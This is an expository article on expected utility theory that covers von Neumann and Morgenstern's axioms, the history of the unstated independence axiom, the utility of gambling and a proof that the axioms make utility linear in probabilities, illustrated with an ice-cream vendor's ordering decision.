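# Linear utility over risk and its alternatives: von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, Choquet expected utility and prospect theory

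## Lotteries, acts and preferences

Decision theory is the study of choices whose outcomes are uncertain. In its standard model, expected utility theory, a person gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, multiplies each utility by the probability of that outcome, adds up the products and picks the option with the highest total. Economists call this total linear in the probabilities because the probabilities enter it only as multipliers. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose choices meet a few simple conditions ranks gambles as if by such a total. From the 1950s on, however, experimenters found that people systematically violate one of those conditions, and theorists built models without linearity. The best known are rank-dependent utility, Choquet expected utility (for gambles whose probabilities nobody knows)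 and prospect theory, which treats gains and losses differently.

The arguments on every side use the same few objects, and an ice-cream order is enough to introduce them.

### The vendor's order

Schmeidler and Wakker's *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation* (1990) gives the example of a market vendor who must decide today whether to order 50 portions of ice cream for tomorrow. Each portion costs $1 and sells for $2. In good weather, the nearby school lets its children go to the market, and the vendor sells everything and makes $50. In bad weather, nobody buys, the ice cream does not keep, and the vendor loses $50. A vendor who orders nothing makes $0.

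The three amounts are the outcomes, or what the chooser may end up with. Outcomes need not be money; they could include a holiday or a successful operation. The two kinds of weather are the states, the ways the world may turn out, over which the vendor has no control. An act is a rule that assigns an outcome to each state (in some later models it assigns a lottery). "Order" assigns a gain of $50 to good weather and a loss of $50 to bad, while "don't order" assigns $0 to both. Two states and three outcomes allow nine such rules, but the vendor can carry out only two of them. Decision theorists usually assume that the vendor can still rank all nine, including the one that gains $50 in bad weather and loses $50 in good. Schmeidler and Wakker admit that assumptions of this kind are sometimes "heroic".

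If the head of the school instead ignores the weather and draws a slip from a hat holding six slips marked "yes" and four marked "no", the vendor knows the probabilities. Ordering is then a lottery, a list of outcomes with known probabilities that sum to one. The vendor gains $50 with probability 0.6 and loses $50 with probability 0.4. Not ordering is also a lottery, which gives $0 with probability 1.

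Suppose the vendor cannot decide and tosses a fair coin, ordering on heads. The result is a mixture, which gives a lottery P with probability a and a lottery Q with probability 1 − a. The vendor's mixture has a 0.3 chance of gaining $50, a 0.2 chance of losing $50 and a 0.5 chance of $0. Treating the coin toss followed by the draw as equivalent to this single lottery is an easily missed assumption about the vendor. A value V for lotteries is linear in probabilities when the value of every mixture is aV(P) + (1 − a)V(Q), the probability-weighted average of the values of its parts.

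With the hat, the vendor faces risk, which is uncertainty with known probabilities, whereas with the weather, and no forecast to go by, the vendor faces ambiguity, which is uncertainty with unknown probabilities. (Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, follows many economists in reserving "uncertainty" for the case without known probabilities; here the word covers both.) A vendor may form a personal degree of belief in good weather, say 0.6, and then treat it like a known probability. Daniel Ellsberg's urn examples started a dispute in 1961 over whether people do this and whether they ought to.

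### Why money would not do

The vendor prefers one option to another if the vendor would choose it over the other, and is indifferent if the two are equally good. Seventeenth-century mathematicians ranked options by the average amount of money, with each amount weighted by its probability. Christiaan Huygens published the first printed treatise on probability in 1657. In one of his examples, someone hides three shillings in one hand and seven in the other and lets you pick a hand. He valued this game at five shillings. By the same rule, the order, with the hat, is worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = $10, so the vendor should place it.

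In 1713 the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who had himself defended this rule, described a dice game that is a counterexample to it. In 1728 Gabriel Cramer simplified this to the coin game now known as the St Petersburg game. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first throw, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on. Heads on the first throw adds ½ × 1 ducat to Paul's expected winnings, heads on the second adds ¼ × 2, and heads on the third adds ⅛ × 4. Each possibility adds half a ducat and there is no limit to the number of throws, so the expected winnings are infinite. Yet Nicolaus thought any fairly reasonable man would gladly sell the chance for twenty ducats.

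Nicolaus proposed changing the probabilities. He suggested that people of good sense treat very unlikely events as impossible, which removes the enormous prizes from the sum. Moscati sees in this something of the probability weighting that prospect theory introduced more than two centuries later. Cramer and, independently, Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli changed the value of the money instead. Daniel's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, English translation 1954) opens with a very poor man who holds a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. He would do well to sell it for 9,000 ducats, and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price, so the worth of a gamble depends on who holds it. Daniel supposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to a person's existing wealth, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. The coin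 game is then worth two ducats to someone who owns nothing, about three to someone with ten ducats, four to someone with a hundred, and six to someone with a thousand.

Each of these figures is a certainty equivalent, the sure amount a person finds exactly as good as a given gamble. If the vendor has $200 and Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, the order (under the hat) is as good as a sure gain of about $3.80, which is well below the expected $10 but still worth having. If the vendor has only $100, the same order is as bad as a sure loss of about $3.30, so the vendor should avoid it. Economists call a person risk averse if their certainty equivalents are below the expected money. With logarithmic utility, this is true of every gamble that is not a sure thing.

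This explains why utility replaces money, but not why anyone should take the average of the utilities. Bernoulli laid the average down as a "fundamental rule", argued for the shape of his curve, and checked the results against games and insurance. One could instead give extra weight to the worst outcome, or ignore tiny chances as his cousin proposed. The long run does not justify averaging utilities either. Over many small bets a gambler's average winnings settle near the expected money because money adds up from bet to bet, but the vendor's utility of wealth does not add up in the same way. Averaging utilities also fails to remove the original problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out that if the prizes are paid in units of utility, two for heads on the first throw, then four, then eight, the expected utility is infinite again. An upper limit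 on utility could prevent this, but Bernoulli's curve cannot.

### What kind of number utility is

An average also needs numbers that represent the size of differences, not just order. A thermoscope, for example, shows only which of two things is warmer. Its readings form an ordinal scale, in which only the order of the numbers matters, so replacing 1, 2, 3 with 1, 2, 300 loses no information. A thermometer also shows how large the differences are. According to *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011), the two instruments could not be distinguished until Joseph Black's work around 1760.

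Thermometer readings form an interval scale. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, used Centigrade and Fahrenheit as examples. The zero and the size of a degree are conventions, and an equation of the form x′ = ax + b converts one scale to the other. Twenty degrees Centigrade is not twice as hot as ten, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. But the difference between 10 and 20 degrees Centigrade is half the difference between 20 and 40 on either scale (18 degrees against 36 in Fahrenheit).

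If the vendor's three outcomes have utilities 0, 0.5 and 1, from worst to best, then with the hat's probabilities ordering has an expected utility of 0.6 and not ordering has 0.5. Raising the middle utility to 0.7 keeps the outcomes in the same order but gives not ordering the higher expected utility. So if utility is only ordinal, the rule of choosing the highest expected utility is not well defined. Doubling all three utilities and adding 5, however, would not change the ranking of any lotteries. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, proves that two sets of utilities rank all lotteries over the same outcomes alike only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

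This is roughly why Bernoulli's theory fell out of favour. Most economists accepted it, with reservations, from the 1870s to the 1910s. Vilfredo Pareto then helped to establish the view that utility only records a person's preference order, and by the early 1940s Bernoulli's theory had few supporters left. Some economists of the 1920s and 1930s tried to recover a measurable utility by asking how strongly people prefer one thing to another. If your preference for $100 over $40 is exactly as strong as your preference for $40 over nothing, then the utility of $40 is halfway between the other two. If people can make such judgments, the result is an interval scale. But this doesn't explain why preferences between gambles should follow average utility, because, as Fishburn remarks, a theory of this type *defines* preference between gambles by expected utility.

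### Starting from choices

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started with preferences among lotteries, put conditions on them (the axioms), and derived from these conditions both the utilities and the rule of averaging. An argument that derives a formula from conditions on observable choices is a behavioural case for that formula.

If a vendor's preferences over a finite list of options are complete and transitive, numbers can represent them. Completeness means that, for any two options, the vendor finds at least one at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Each option's score is the number of options on the list, including itself, that it is at least as good as. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity A is also at least as good as everything B is at least as good as, so A's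 score is no lower. If A is not at least as good as B, then by completeness B is better, and B's score is strictly higher because it includes B itself and A's does not. A therefore scores at least as high as B exactly when A is at least as good as B, which is what it means for numbers to represent a preference. The scale is only ordinal, because the two conditions do not determine the size of the gaps between scores.

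The two conditions concern only choices, so they don't assume that the vendor has scores in mind, and one observed cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) would refute them. With finitely many options, they imply that the scores exist, so anyone who rejects the scores has to say which condition fails. With infinitely many options, the two conditions are no longer enough. Luce and Suppes (1974), in *Theory of Measurement*, give the example of a ranking that goes by one quality and uses a second only to break ties. The ranking is consistent, but no assignment of single numbers reproduces it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern therefore needed a continuity condition and, above all, a condition on mixtures, the independence axiom, to get from an ordering to an average of utilities. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage did the same for acts, deriving the probabilities as well as the utilities.

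If the vendor meets these conditions, we can measure the utilities with a few questions. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, so we can give losing $50 a utility of 0 and gaining $50 a utility of 1. We then ask the vendor for the certainty equivalent of a fifty-fifty gamble between the two, which has a utility of ½. Further gambles between sums whose utilities are known give the utilities of other sums.

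### The probability triangle

Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, compares theories using a triangle in which each point is a lottery over three fixed outcomes. The horizontal axis shows the probability of the worst outcome and the vertical axis the probability of the best. The middle outcome gets the remaining probability. For the vendor, the origin is a sure $0, the right-hand corner a sure loss of $50, and the top corner a sure gain of $50. Ordering under the hat is the point (0.4, 0.6), on the slanted edge. The coin toss between ordering and not ordering is (0.2, 0.3), halfway between those two options. Every mixture of two lotteries lies on the straight line between them.

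A move upward shifts probability from the middle outcome to the best, and a move to the left shifts it from the worst to the middle. Either move gives a lottery that stochastically dominates the old one, meaning that it has at least as high a chance of reaching each outcome level and a higher chance of reaching some level. For example, an order under a hat with seven "yes" slips dominates an order under a hat with six. Neither ordering nor not ordering dominates the other, because ordering gives a better chance of reaching $50 but a worse chance of reaching at least $0. Preferring more money to less therefore does not settle the vendor's problem.

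An indifference curve joins the points that a person finds equally good. If value is linear in probabilities, these curves are parallel straight lines. Lines of equal expected money have slope 1 in the vendor's triangle because the gain and the loss are the same size, and a risk-averse person's indifference lines are steeper. If the vendor has $200 and Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, the indifference lines have a slope of about 1.29. The line from the origin to the order has slope 1.5, so the order lies above the indifference line through $0 and the vendor should place it. With $100, the indifference lines' slope is about 1.71, so the order lies below the line through $0 and the vendor should not place it. In models that give up linearity, indifference curves can bend or fan out.

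### Describing and prescribing

The word "should" in the last paragraph can be a prediction or advice. Economists use expected utility as a descriptive theory when they say what vendors do, and as a normative theory when they say what a rational vendor would do. The founders mixed the two. Bernoulli recommended his rule to merchants and wrote that anyone who stakes a whole fortune "acts like a simpleton", but he also cited the agreement of his results with experience as evidence that they were right.

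If an experiment shows that most vendors break one of the axioms, the theory is wrong as a description of vendors. Someone who defends the theory as advice can reply that the vendors made a mistake, as people do in arithmetic. That reply is much weaker if the vendors reconsider their choices after someone has explained the axiom to them and still stand by them.

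## The von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms and the unstated independence condition

The theory of games in von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* needs numerical payoffs. For most of the book they take the payoffs to be money, and they call their attitude to utility "mainly opportunistic". But most economists in 1944 held that utility records only an order of preference, so von Neumann and Morgenstern added about fifteen pages to argue that anyone who accepts the order needs to assume very little more to get numerical utilities. The list of axioms in those pages omits independence, the condition that later drew most of the criticism, although the theorem fails without it.

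### Temperature, tea and milk

Von Neumann and Morgenstern begin by comparing utility with heat. People could feel that one body was warmer than another long before they could measure the difference. Nobody then could have guessed that heat would need two numbers, a quantity of heat and a temperature. Economists should therefore be slow to conclude that utility can never be a number.

Thermometers turned a mere ordering of temperatures into an interval scale, and thermodynamics later fixed the zero. To make utility more than an ordering, economists likewise needed a further relation or operation that observers could check repeatedly. Pareto had pointed out that judgments of equal differences in utility would suffice, but von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted that anyone could observe such judgments reproducibly. They proposed combining alternatives with stated probabilities instead.

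Von Neumann and Morgenstern call mixing a "natural" operation, by analogy with physics. The mass of two bodies together is the sum of their masses. You cannot add two positions, but you can find the centre of gravity of two weights placed at them. Mixing works in the same way. In the probability triangle, the mixture of P and Q with probabilities a and 1 − a is the centre of gravity of a weight a at P and 1 − a at Q.

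Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, and is offered either a cup of coffee or an equal chance of tea or milk. If they choose the coffee, this is evidence that they prefer coffee to milk by more than they prefer tea to coffee. We can put a number on this by varying the chance of tea until they are indifferent between the two options. If that happens at 0.7, coffee lies seven-tenths of the way from milk to tea in utility.

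A sceptic could object that this method assumes what it is meant to establish, namely that one preference can exceed another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern reply that they ask only which of two options a person prefers, which an experimenter can find out "by mere 'questioning'". This answers the objection, but a person who simply hates not knowing what they will drink also takes the coffee, and the method then gives coffee a high utility. As Fishburn explains, utilities found in this way need not agree with utilities based on strength of preference, and the two can rank gambles differently. The economist William Baumol called the new quantity "the cardinal utility which is ordinal", because it has a scale like a thermometer's but is based only on rankings.

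The method also requires probabilities that are already numbers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern set aside the view of probability as a personal estimate and took it to be a long-run frequency. Their theory therefore covers the vendor's hat, and also the weather where long records supply a frequency. They treat the weather in agriculture as a purely statistical matter. The theory does not cover a vendor who has no such record. They mention in a footnote that one could axiomatise probability and preference together, which Savage did ten years later.

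### The three groups of axioms

The letters u, v and w in the axioms stand for what von Neumann and Morgenstern call utilities, but they can be read as lotteries for now. For a strictly between 0 and 1, au + (1 − a)v is a mixture of u and v, and u > v means that u is preferable to v.

Axiom group 3:A concerns the ordering. For any u and v, exactly one of u = v, u > v and v > u holds, and if u > v and v > w, then u > w. Von Neumann and Morgenstern call the second condition, transitivity, plausible and generally accepted. They were less sure of the first, completeness, and write that it may be more realistic to allow for a person who can neither choose between two things nor call them equally desirable. They defend completeness on the grounds that the indifference curves their critics preferred need it too. They expected that a theory without completeness would still be possible, with each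 utility made up of several numbers instead of one.

Group 3:B connects the ordering with mixing. If v is better than u, then a chance of v with u otherwise is better than u, and the same holds with "worse" in place of "better". These two conditions place a mixture between its parts. The reason given is that a mixture never delivers both parts, so they cannot help or spoil each other. The other two conditions in the group say that small enough chances have small effects. If w is better than u, and v is better still, then however desirable v is, some chance of it is so small that u mixed with it remains worse than w. The same applies to bad outcomes. If the vendor prefers a gain of $50 to nothing, then some chance of a disaster is small enough to accept for the sake of the gain. Someone who would accept no chance of death for $50 violates this condition. Fishburn regards a continuity condition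 of this sort as "more a concession to our system of real numbers" than a demand of reason.

Under the axioms in group 3:C, neither the order in which the parts of a mixture are named nor the number of stages matters. Suppose the vendor tosses a coin, loses $50 on tails, and on heads draws from the hat, with a 0.6 chance of gaining $50 and a 0.4 chance of losing $50. The axiom equates this with a single draw that has a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 chance of the gain. The arithmetic is indisputable, but the axiom also implies that the vendor does not care about the extra stage. Von Neumann and Morgenstern noticed this and suggested that the condition might have "a deeper significance".

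Von Neumann and Morgenstern use these axioms to derive a number for every utility. Better utilities get higher numbers, and the number of a mixture is the weighted average of the numbers of its parts. Only the choice of zero and unit is arbitrary. The next section gives the proof.

### The missing condition

The independence axiom requires that if a person prefers lottery P to lottery Q, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion preserves that preference. Group 3:B covers only the special case in which the third lottery is P or Q itself. If the listed axioms are read as statements about lotteries, a vendor could satisfy all of them and still violate independence.

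One such vendor rates a lottery over the three ice-cream outcomes by adding the chance of gaining $50 to half the chance of $0, then dividing the sum by one plus the chance of losing $50. A sure $0 is rated 0.5. A gamble with a two-thirds chance of the gain and a one-third chance of the loss is rated ⅔ divided by 1⅓, which is also 0.5, so the vendor finds the two equally good. If each is mixed half and half with a sure loss of $50, the first becomes an even chance of $0 or the loss, rated 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17. The second becomes a one-third chance of the gain and a two-thirds chance of the loss, rated 0.2, so the vendor now prefers the second.

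These ratings still satisfy every condition on the list. They are single numbers, so the ordering is complete and transitive. When one mixes two lotteries, the numerator and denominator of the mixture's rating are averages of those of the two lotteries, so its rating falls between theirs. Small chances have small effects, and the ratings depend only on the final probabilities. Chew and Fishburn developed models of this kind in 1983, and decision theorists call them betweenness models.

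How, then, could von Neumann and Morgenstern prove their theorem? Their letters do not stand for lotteries. As Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, explain, a "utility" in the axioms corresponds to an indifference class, the set of all lotteries that a person finds exactly as good as one another. The sign u = v means that u and v are one and the same class. For the vendor above, the sure $0 and the two-thirds gamble belong to a single class. Mix this class evenly with the class of the sure loss, and what is the result? It has a rating of 0.17 or 0.2, depending on which member one picks, so the mixture of the two classes does not exist. Mixing classes makes sense only if a person can swap one lottery for an equally good one inside any mixture without making the mixture better or worse:

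if P ~ P′, then aP + (1 − a)Q ~ aP′ + (1 − a)Q,

where ~ means "is exactly as good as". This is independence, stated for indifference. Given the usual ordering and continuity conditions, it is equivalent to the version for strict preference. By writing au + (1 − a)v for classes, the two authors assumed it without listing it.

The assumption enters in one sentence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern say they have assumed only that people can combine imagined events with probabilities, and continue: "And therefore the same must be assumed for the utilities attached to them". The "therefore" is a mistake, or at least a large step. In physics the corresponding step rests on experiments showing that if you replace one of two bodies with another of equal mass, their combined mass stays the same. Equal volumes of different liquids are not interchangeable in this way. A litre of alcohol added to a litre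 of alcohol makes two litres, but a litre of water added to a litre of alcohol makes noticeably less. Whether people treat equally good lotteries as interchangeable is likewise an empirical question, and Fishburn and Wakker point out that the condition lacks the empirical standing of its counterpart for masses.

The unstated condition took several years to come to light. According to Fishburn, von Neumann and Morgenstern "divided out indifference without warning", and readers got no clarification until the second edition of 1947, which was the first to print the proof. Norman Dalkey, of the RAND Corporation, may have been the first to see the problem. In a 1949 paper he read the utilities as indifference classes and observed that this reading requires a further axiom, that two objects with the same utility are interchangeable in an option with a third. Few people noticed, but Edmond Malinvaud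 made the point in print in 1952, and Fishburn and Wakker credit him with clearing up the confusion.

Others had meanwhile begun to state the condition openly because expected utility clearly requires it. It first appeared in a journal in April 1950, twice in the same issue of *Econometrica*. Marschak (1950), in *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility*, made it the fourth of his postulates on rational choice, and John Nash used it in his paper on bargaining, but neither claimed to have discovered it. Marschak's version came out of discussions with colleagues at the Cowles Commission, an economics research institute. Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues (2016), who collected letters and recollections from several of the people involved, think it plausible that Nash found the condition on his own.

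Von Neumann and Morgenstern never added the independence axiom. In the preface to the 1953 edition, they wrote that their discussion of natural operations covered "the relevant substrate" of what they called the Samuelson–Malinvaud independence axiom. That fairly describes where the assumption is, but leaving it unstated makes it harder for readers to find and reject.

### Alternatives that exclude each other

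The main defence of independence was already in the 1944 text. The alternatives in a mixture are mutually exclusive, so they cannot complement each other as goods in a shopping basket can. A left shoe is worth more to someone who has the right one, and apples are worth less to someone with plenty of pears, so your preference between a left shoe and an apple can reasonably depend on what else is in the basket. In a lottery, however, you never receive both the shoe and the apple, so the one you miss is not there to be combined with the one you get.

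Fishburn explains this in the usual way, by picturing the mixture in two stages. For the vendor with the odd ratings, a coin toss comes first. On tails the vendor loses $50 under either option, and on heads the vendor gets either a sure $0 or the two-thirds gamble, which this vendor finds equally good. The argument is that neither option should then be better before the toss. The vendor can answer that a gamble in two stages is not the same as the single lottery with the same odds, or that the loss avoided on heads still affects what the remaining options are worth. Both answers have defenders, and the debate over them belongs with the arguments from sequences of choices.

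The fact that a lottery's outcomes are mutually exclusive is not enough to justify independence, because it concerns outcomes after the lottery is resolved, while a person chooses beforehand, when all the outcomes are still possible. The bad outcomes that a lottery might bring can change how someone feels about the good ones, and certainty may have value in itself. Allais based his objection on this. *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* (Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker, 2004) also reports medical evidence from a study by Bleichrodt and Pinto. Participants preferred death to a severely impaired state of health after a stroke, but the preference reversed when each had a probability of only 0.25, with full recovery otherwise. The chance of full recovery changed the ranking even though full recovery excludes both of the other outcomes.

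### Samuelson and Savage in 1950

Paul Samuelson had good reason to be suspicious of expected utility. In his 1940 doctoral thesis, he had worked out when the utility of a basket of goods is the sum of a separate utility for each good. This condition is demanding because it excludes every kind of complementarity, and expected utility has the same additive form. In *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*, Moscati (2016) reconstructs from letters how Samuelson went from writing three papers attacking the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms between mid-April and early May 1950 to resolutely supporting them by 1952.

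Savage was on the other side, and he was the first to concede a logical point. In 1948 he and Milton Friedman had claimed that expected utility follows if every mixture ranks between its parts. Samuelson, who had learned of the independence axiom from Marschak, convinced him by letter that this condition is too weak and that the theorem needs full independence. The vendor with the odd ratings is a counterexample to the 1948 claim. Savage acknowledged the correction in print in 1951.

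In return, Savage persuaded Samuelson that a rational person ought to satisfy the independence axiom. According to Fishburn and Wakker, he first used a book-making argument, which aims to show that a person who violates the axiom will accept a set of bets that loses whatever happens. *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), a short note based on Moscati's article, credits one sentence in a letter from Savage. Savage wrote that if one action never has a worse consequence than another, and has a better one in some possible event, then "any sane preferer" would prefer it. Samuelson wrote that "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'" had convinced him, and that he found this more persuasive than the argument about bets. The three accounts are compatible, since more than one argument may have influenced him.

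Samuelson (1952) published the argument from exclusivity in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom*, and an editorial note in the same journal wrongly credited him with the axiom. Several later writers repeated the error, although Samuelson had credited Marschak, Nash and Dalkey.

Savage turned the idea into what he called the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win the next election, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy it even without knowing who will win. In its modern form, the principle is that a choice between two acts should not depend on the states in which both give the same outcome.

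The sure-thing principle applies to acts, so it does not need known probabilities. Fishburn and Wakker show that if the states are divided into at least three events and the usual ordering and continuity conditions hold, the principle makes the value of an act a sum, V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … + Vₙ(xₙ), with one term for the outcome in each event. This is weaker than expected utility because the functions V₁, V₂ and so on can be quite different, as when an umbrella is worth more in the rain. If the events are equally likely and the person cares only about the resulting lottery, moving the outcomes around among the events does not change the act's value, so the functions must be the same apart from added constants. If the common function is written as U/n, the sum is the expected value of U. The sure-thing principle and independence are therefore equivalent under known probabilities, but deriving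 one from the other uses the assumption that only the lottery matters.

### The utility of gambling

Friedman and Savage tried to explain why the same people buy insurance and lottery tickets by proposing that the utility curve for money first flattens and then steepens. Samuelson thought this was ridiculous and remarked, "There's as much to be learned about gambling from Dostoyevsky as from Pascal". Dostoyevsky's gamblers play because they want to play. If that is a motive, it is unclear where it fits in a theory that values a gamble by the average utility of its outcomes.

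After deriving the average from their axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern asked whether they had shown too much, since a person might get some pleasure or displeasure from the mere act of taking a chance, which averaging utilities leaves out. They answered that their axioms do not try to exclude this. The rule about stages comes closest to doing so, because someone who enjoys the draw itself may prefer two draws to one. But they had practically defined utility as whatever makes the calculation of averages legitimate. They concluded that a "specific utility of gambling" could not be "formulated free of contradiction on this level", and added in a footnote that anyone who has seriously tried to axiomatise the notion will probably agree.

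Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility does not measure satisfaction, and they allow that a more refined psychology might need something more. But they rule out a separate term for the thrill of gambling for a person who satisfies the axioms. Suppose someone values any gamble at its expected money plus $2 for the excitement. An even chance of $50 or $49 is then worth $51.50, and they prefer it to a sure $50. Group 3:B forbids this preference, because a mixture of $50 with something worse has to be worse than $50. The choice also violates stochastic dominance, because the gamble never pays more than $50 and sometimes pays less.

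Diecidue and colleagues prove that the problem is almost unavoidable. In their model, a person ranks gambles by expected utility with one function, u, and values sure outcomes with another, v. If certainty adds value to some outcome x, so that v(x) is higher than u(x), then adding a tiny chance of something better turns x into a gamble whose value is close to u(x), which is below v(x). The person therefore turns down a gamble that is never worse than x and sometimes better. If v(x) is lower than u(x), a tiny chance of something worse produces the opposite mistake. The two functions can differ without causing such a mistake only at the best or worst possible outcome. Diecidue and colleagues suggest that von Neumann and Morgenstern may have foreseen such a violation when they wrote of a contradiction. Diecidue and colleagues acknowledge that this is a guess, but it makes good sense of an otherwise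 cryptic footnote.

So a utility of gambling can be formulated if one gives up some other condition. Fishburn's *A Simple Model for the Utility of Gambling* (1980) adds a gambling term to expected utility whenever a person compares a gamble with a sure thing. Another approach keeps stochastic dominance and drops transitivity. Economists had talked about the pleasure of gambling for a century without a theory of it. One reason is that if this pleasure can take any size for any pair of options, it fits any set of choices, including cyclic ones.

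A premium on certainty can also be sensible. If the vendor has to pay a lawyer to draw up any contract that depends on chance, a sure $50 is better than a gamble between $50 and $51. This preference fits the axioms if the fee is counted as part of the outcomes. The excitement of gambling is harder to include, because the axioms require that any outcome can also be had for sure, and nobody can offer "$50 and the thrill of having gambled for it" without a gamble.

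## How the axioms make utility linear in probabilities

Textbooks no longer use von Neumann and Morgenstern's own list of axioms. They state independence openly, and they apply the axioms to lotteries themselves instead of to classes of equally good lotteries. Fishburn uses a version that N. E. Jensen published in 1967. Write P ≻ Q for "P is better than Q", where P, Q and R are any lotteries. Jensen's axioms are:

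- Weak order: preferences are complete and transitive.
- Continuity: if P ≻ Q ≻ R, then some mixture of P and R is better than Q, and some mixture of P and R is worse than Q. In both mixtures P and R each have a chance above zero.
- Independence: if P ≻ Q, then aP + (1 − a)R ≻ aQ + (1 − a)R for every a strictly between 0 and 1.

The proof also needs independence for indifference, which Fishburn derives from Jensen's axioms with some effort. Denti's MIT course notes, *Expected Utility* (2015), make the proof much shorter by using a single axiom for both strict preference and indifference: P is at least as good as Q exactly when aP + (1 − a)R is at least as good as aQ + (1 − a)R.

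The old axiom about the number of stages is missing from the list because authors now include it in the definitions. *Measure of Morality* (2025), for instance, identifies compound lotteries with "their reduced forms" before stating any axiom. The proof relies on this whenever it treats a mixture of mixtures as a single lottery.

### The proof for finitely many outcomes

Since preferences are complete and transitive and the list of outcomes is finite, there is a best outcome b and a worst outcome w. No lottery is better than b, because if we replace a lottery's outcomes with b one at a time, independence ensures that no replacement makes the lottery worse, and the last one leaves a sure b. Likewise, no lottery is worse than w. If b and w are equally good, so are all lotteries, and we can give every outcome a utility of 0. Suppose from now on that b ≻ w, and let B(t) be the lottery that gives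 b with probability t and w otherwise.

A higher chance of b is better. Let s and t be two chances of b, with s the larger. Replacing b with w in B(s) gives w for sure, and by independence this is worse, so B(s) is better than w. B(t) is a mixture that gives B(s) with probability t/s and w otherwise. (For example, a 0.3 chance of b is a coin toss between a 0.6 chance of b and a sure w.) Replacing the w in this mixture with the better lottery B(s) gives B(s) for sure. So B(s) ≻ B(t), again by independence.

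Every lottery P is as good as B(t) for exactly one t. If P is as good as b or w, that t is 1 or 0. Otherwise P lies strictly between b and w. B(t) improves as t rises from 0 to 1, because a higher chance of b is better, so it starts out worse than P and ends up better. There is therefore a cutoff c such that B(t) is worse than P for every t below c and better than P for every t above c.

Suppose B(c) were better than P. Then B(c) ≻ P ≻ w, and by continuity some mixture of B(c) and w is still better than P. But this mixture gives b with a chance below c, and we have just seen that all such lotteries are worse than P. If B(c) were worse than P, continuity would give a mixture of b and B(c) that is also worse than P. But this mixture gives b with a chance above c, and all such lotteries are better than P. So by completeness, P and B(c) are equally good. No other chance of b gives a lottery equally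 good as P, since higher chances give better lotteries and lower chances give worse ones. We define U(P) as c.

U is linear in probabilities. P is as good as B(U(P)), and Q is as good as B(U(Q)). Take the mixture aP + (1 − a)Q and swap P and then Q for these equivalents. By independence, neither swap makes the mixture better or worse. Only b and w are now possible, and the total chance of b is aU(P) + (1 − a)U(Q). Therefore

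U(aP + (1 − a)Q) = aU(P) + (1 − a)U(Q).

Let u(x) be the equivalent chance of getting outcome x for sure. Any lottery is a mixture of sure outcomes, so if P gives x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, applying linearity repeatedly gives U(P) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), the expected utility of P. Since a higher chance of b is better, transitivity implies that P ≻ Q exactly when U(P) > U(Q), so the person ranks lotteries by expected utility.

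Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. Independence, for example, holds because multiplying both sides of U(P) > U(Q) by a positive a and adding (1 − a)U(R) preserves the inequality.

How much freedom is left in the numbers? Let V be any other linear function that ranks lotteries in the same way. P is as good as B(U(P)), so V must give the two the same value:

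V(P) = U(P)V(b) + (1 − U(P))V(w) = V(w) + (V(b) − V(w))U(P).

So V is U times a positive constant, plus another constant. The person's preferences fix everything except the zero and the unit.

The axioms determine U, up to the choice of zero and unit, only among functions that are linear in the probabilities. The cube of U ranks all lotteries as U does, but it is not linear. A person can therefore satisfy the axioms without calculating any averages. The theorem shows that ranking lotteries by their average utility reproduces the person's own ranking.

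### Tea, coffee and milk

Suppose that someone likes tea best and milk least, and finds a sure coffee as good as a 0.6 chance of tea and a 0.4 chance of milk. Then u(tea) = 1, u(coffee) = 0.6 and u(milk) = 0. A café offers a lottery with a 0.5 chance of tea, a 0.3 chance of coffee and a 0.2 chance of milk. Independence lets us replace the coffee with its equivalent gamble, which turns the 0.3 chance of coffee into a 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 chance of tea and a 0.12 chance of milk. The lottery now gives a 0.68 chance of tea and a 0.32 chance of milk.

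So the lottery is better than a sure coffee, which is worth 0.6. It is slightly worse than a lottery with a 0.4 chance of tea, 0.5 of coffee and 0.1 of milk, which is worth 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Neither lottery stochastically dominates the other, so we needed the judgement about coffee to rank them.

If the café adds hot chocolate to the menu and this person likes it better than tea, the old utilities can stay. Suppose tea is as good to them as a 25% chance of hot chocolate and a 75% chance of milk. Then 1 = 0.25 × u(hot chocolate), so hot chocolate has a utility of 4. Fishburn uses the same method for an infinite list of outcomes with no best or worst. He assigns utilities of 0 and 1 to two lotteries, constructs utility scales between wider and wider limits, and shows that the scales agree wherever they overlap.

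When a lottery can have infinitely many prizes, the axioms still give a linear value, but linearity alone no longer makes it an average of utilities. The usual remedy is to assume a stronger kind of continuity. *A von Neumann–Morgenstern Representation Result without Weak Continuity Assumption* (Delbaen, Drapeau and Kupper, 2011) shows that for lotteries over an interval of money amounts, it is enough to assume instead that the person respects stochastic dominance.

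### Straight and parallel lines

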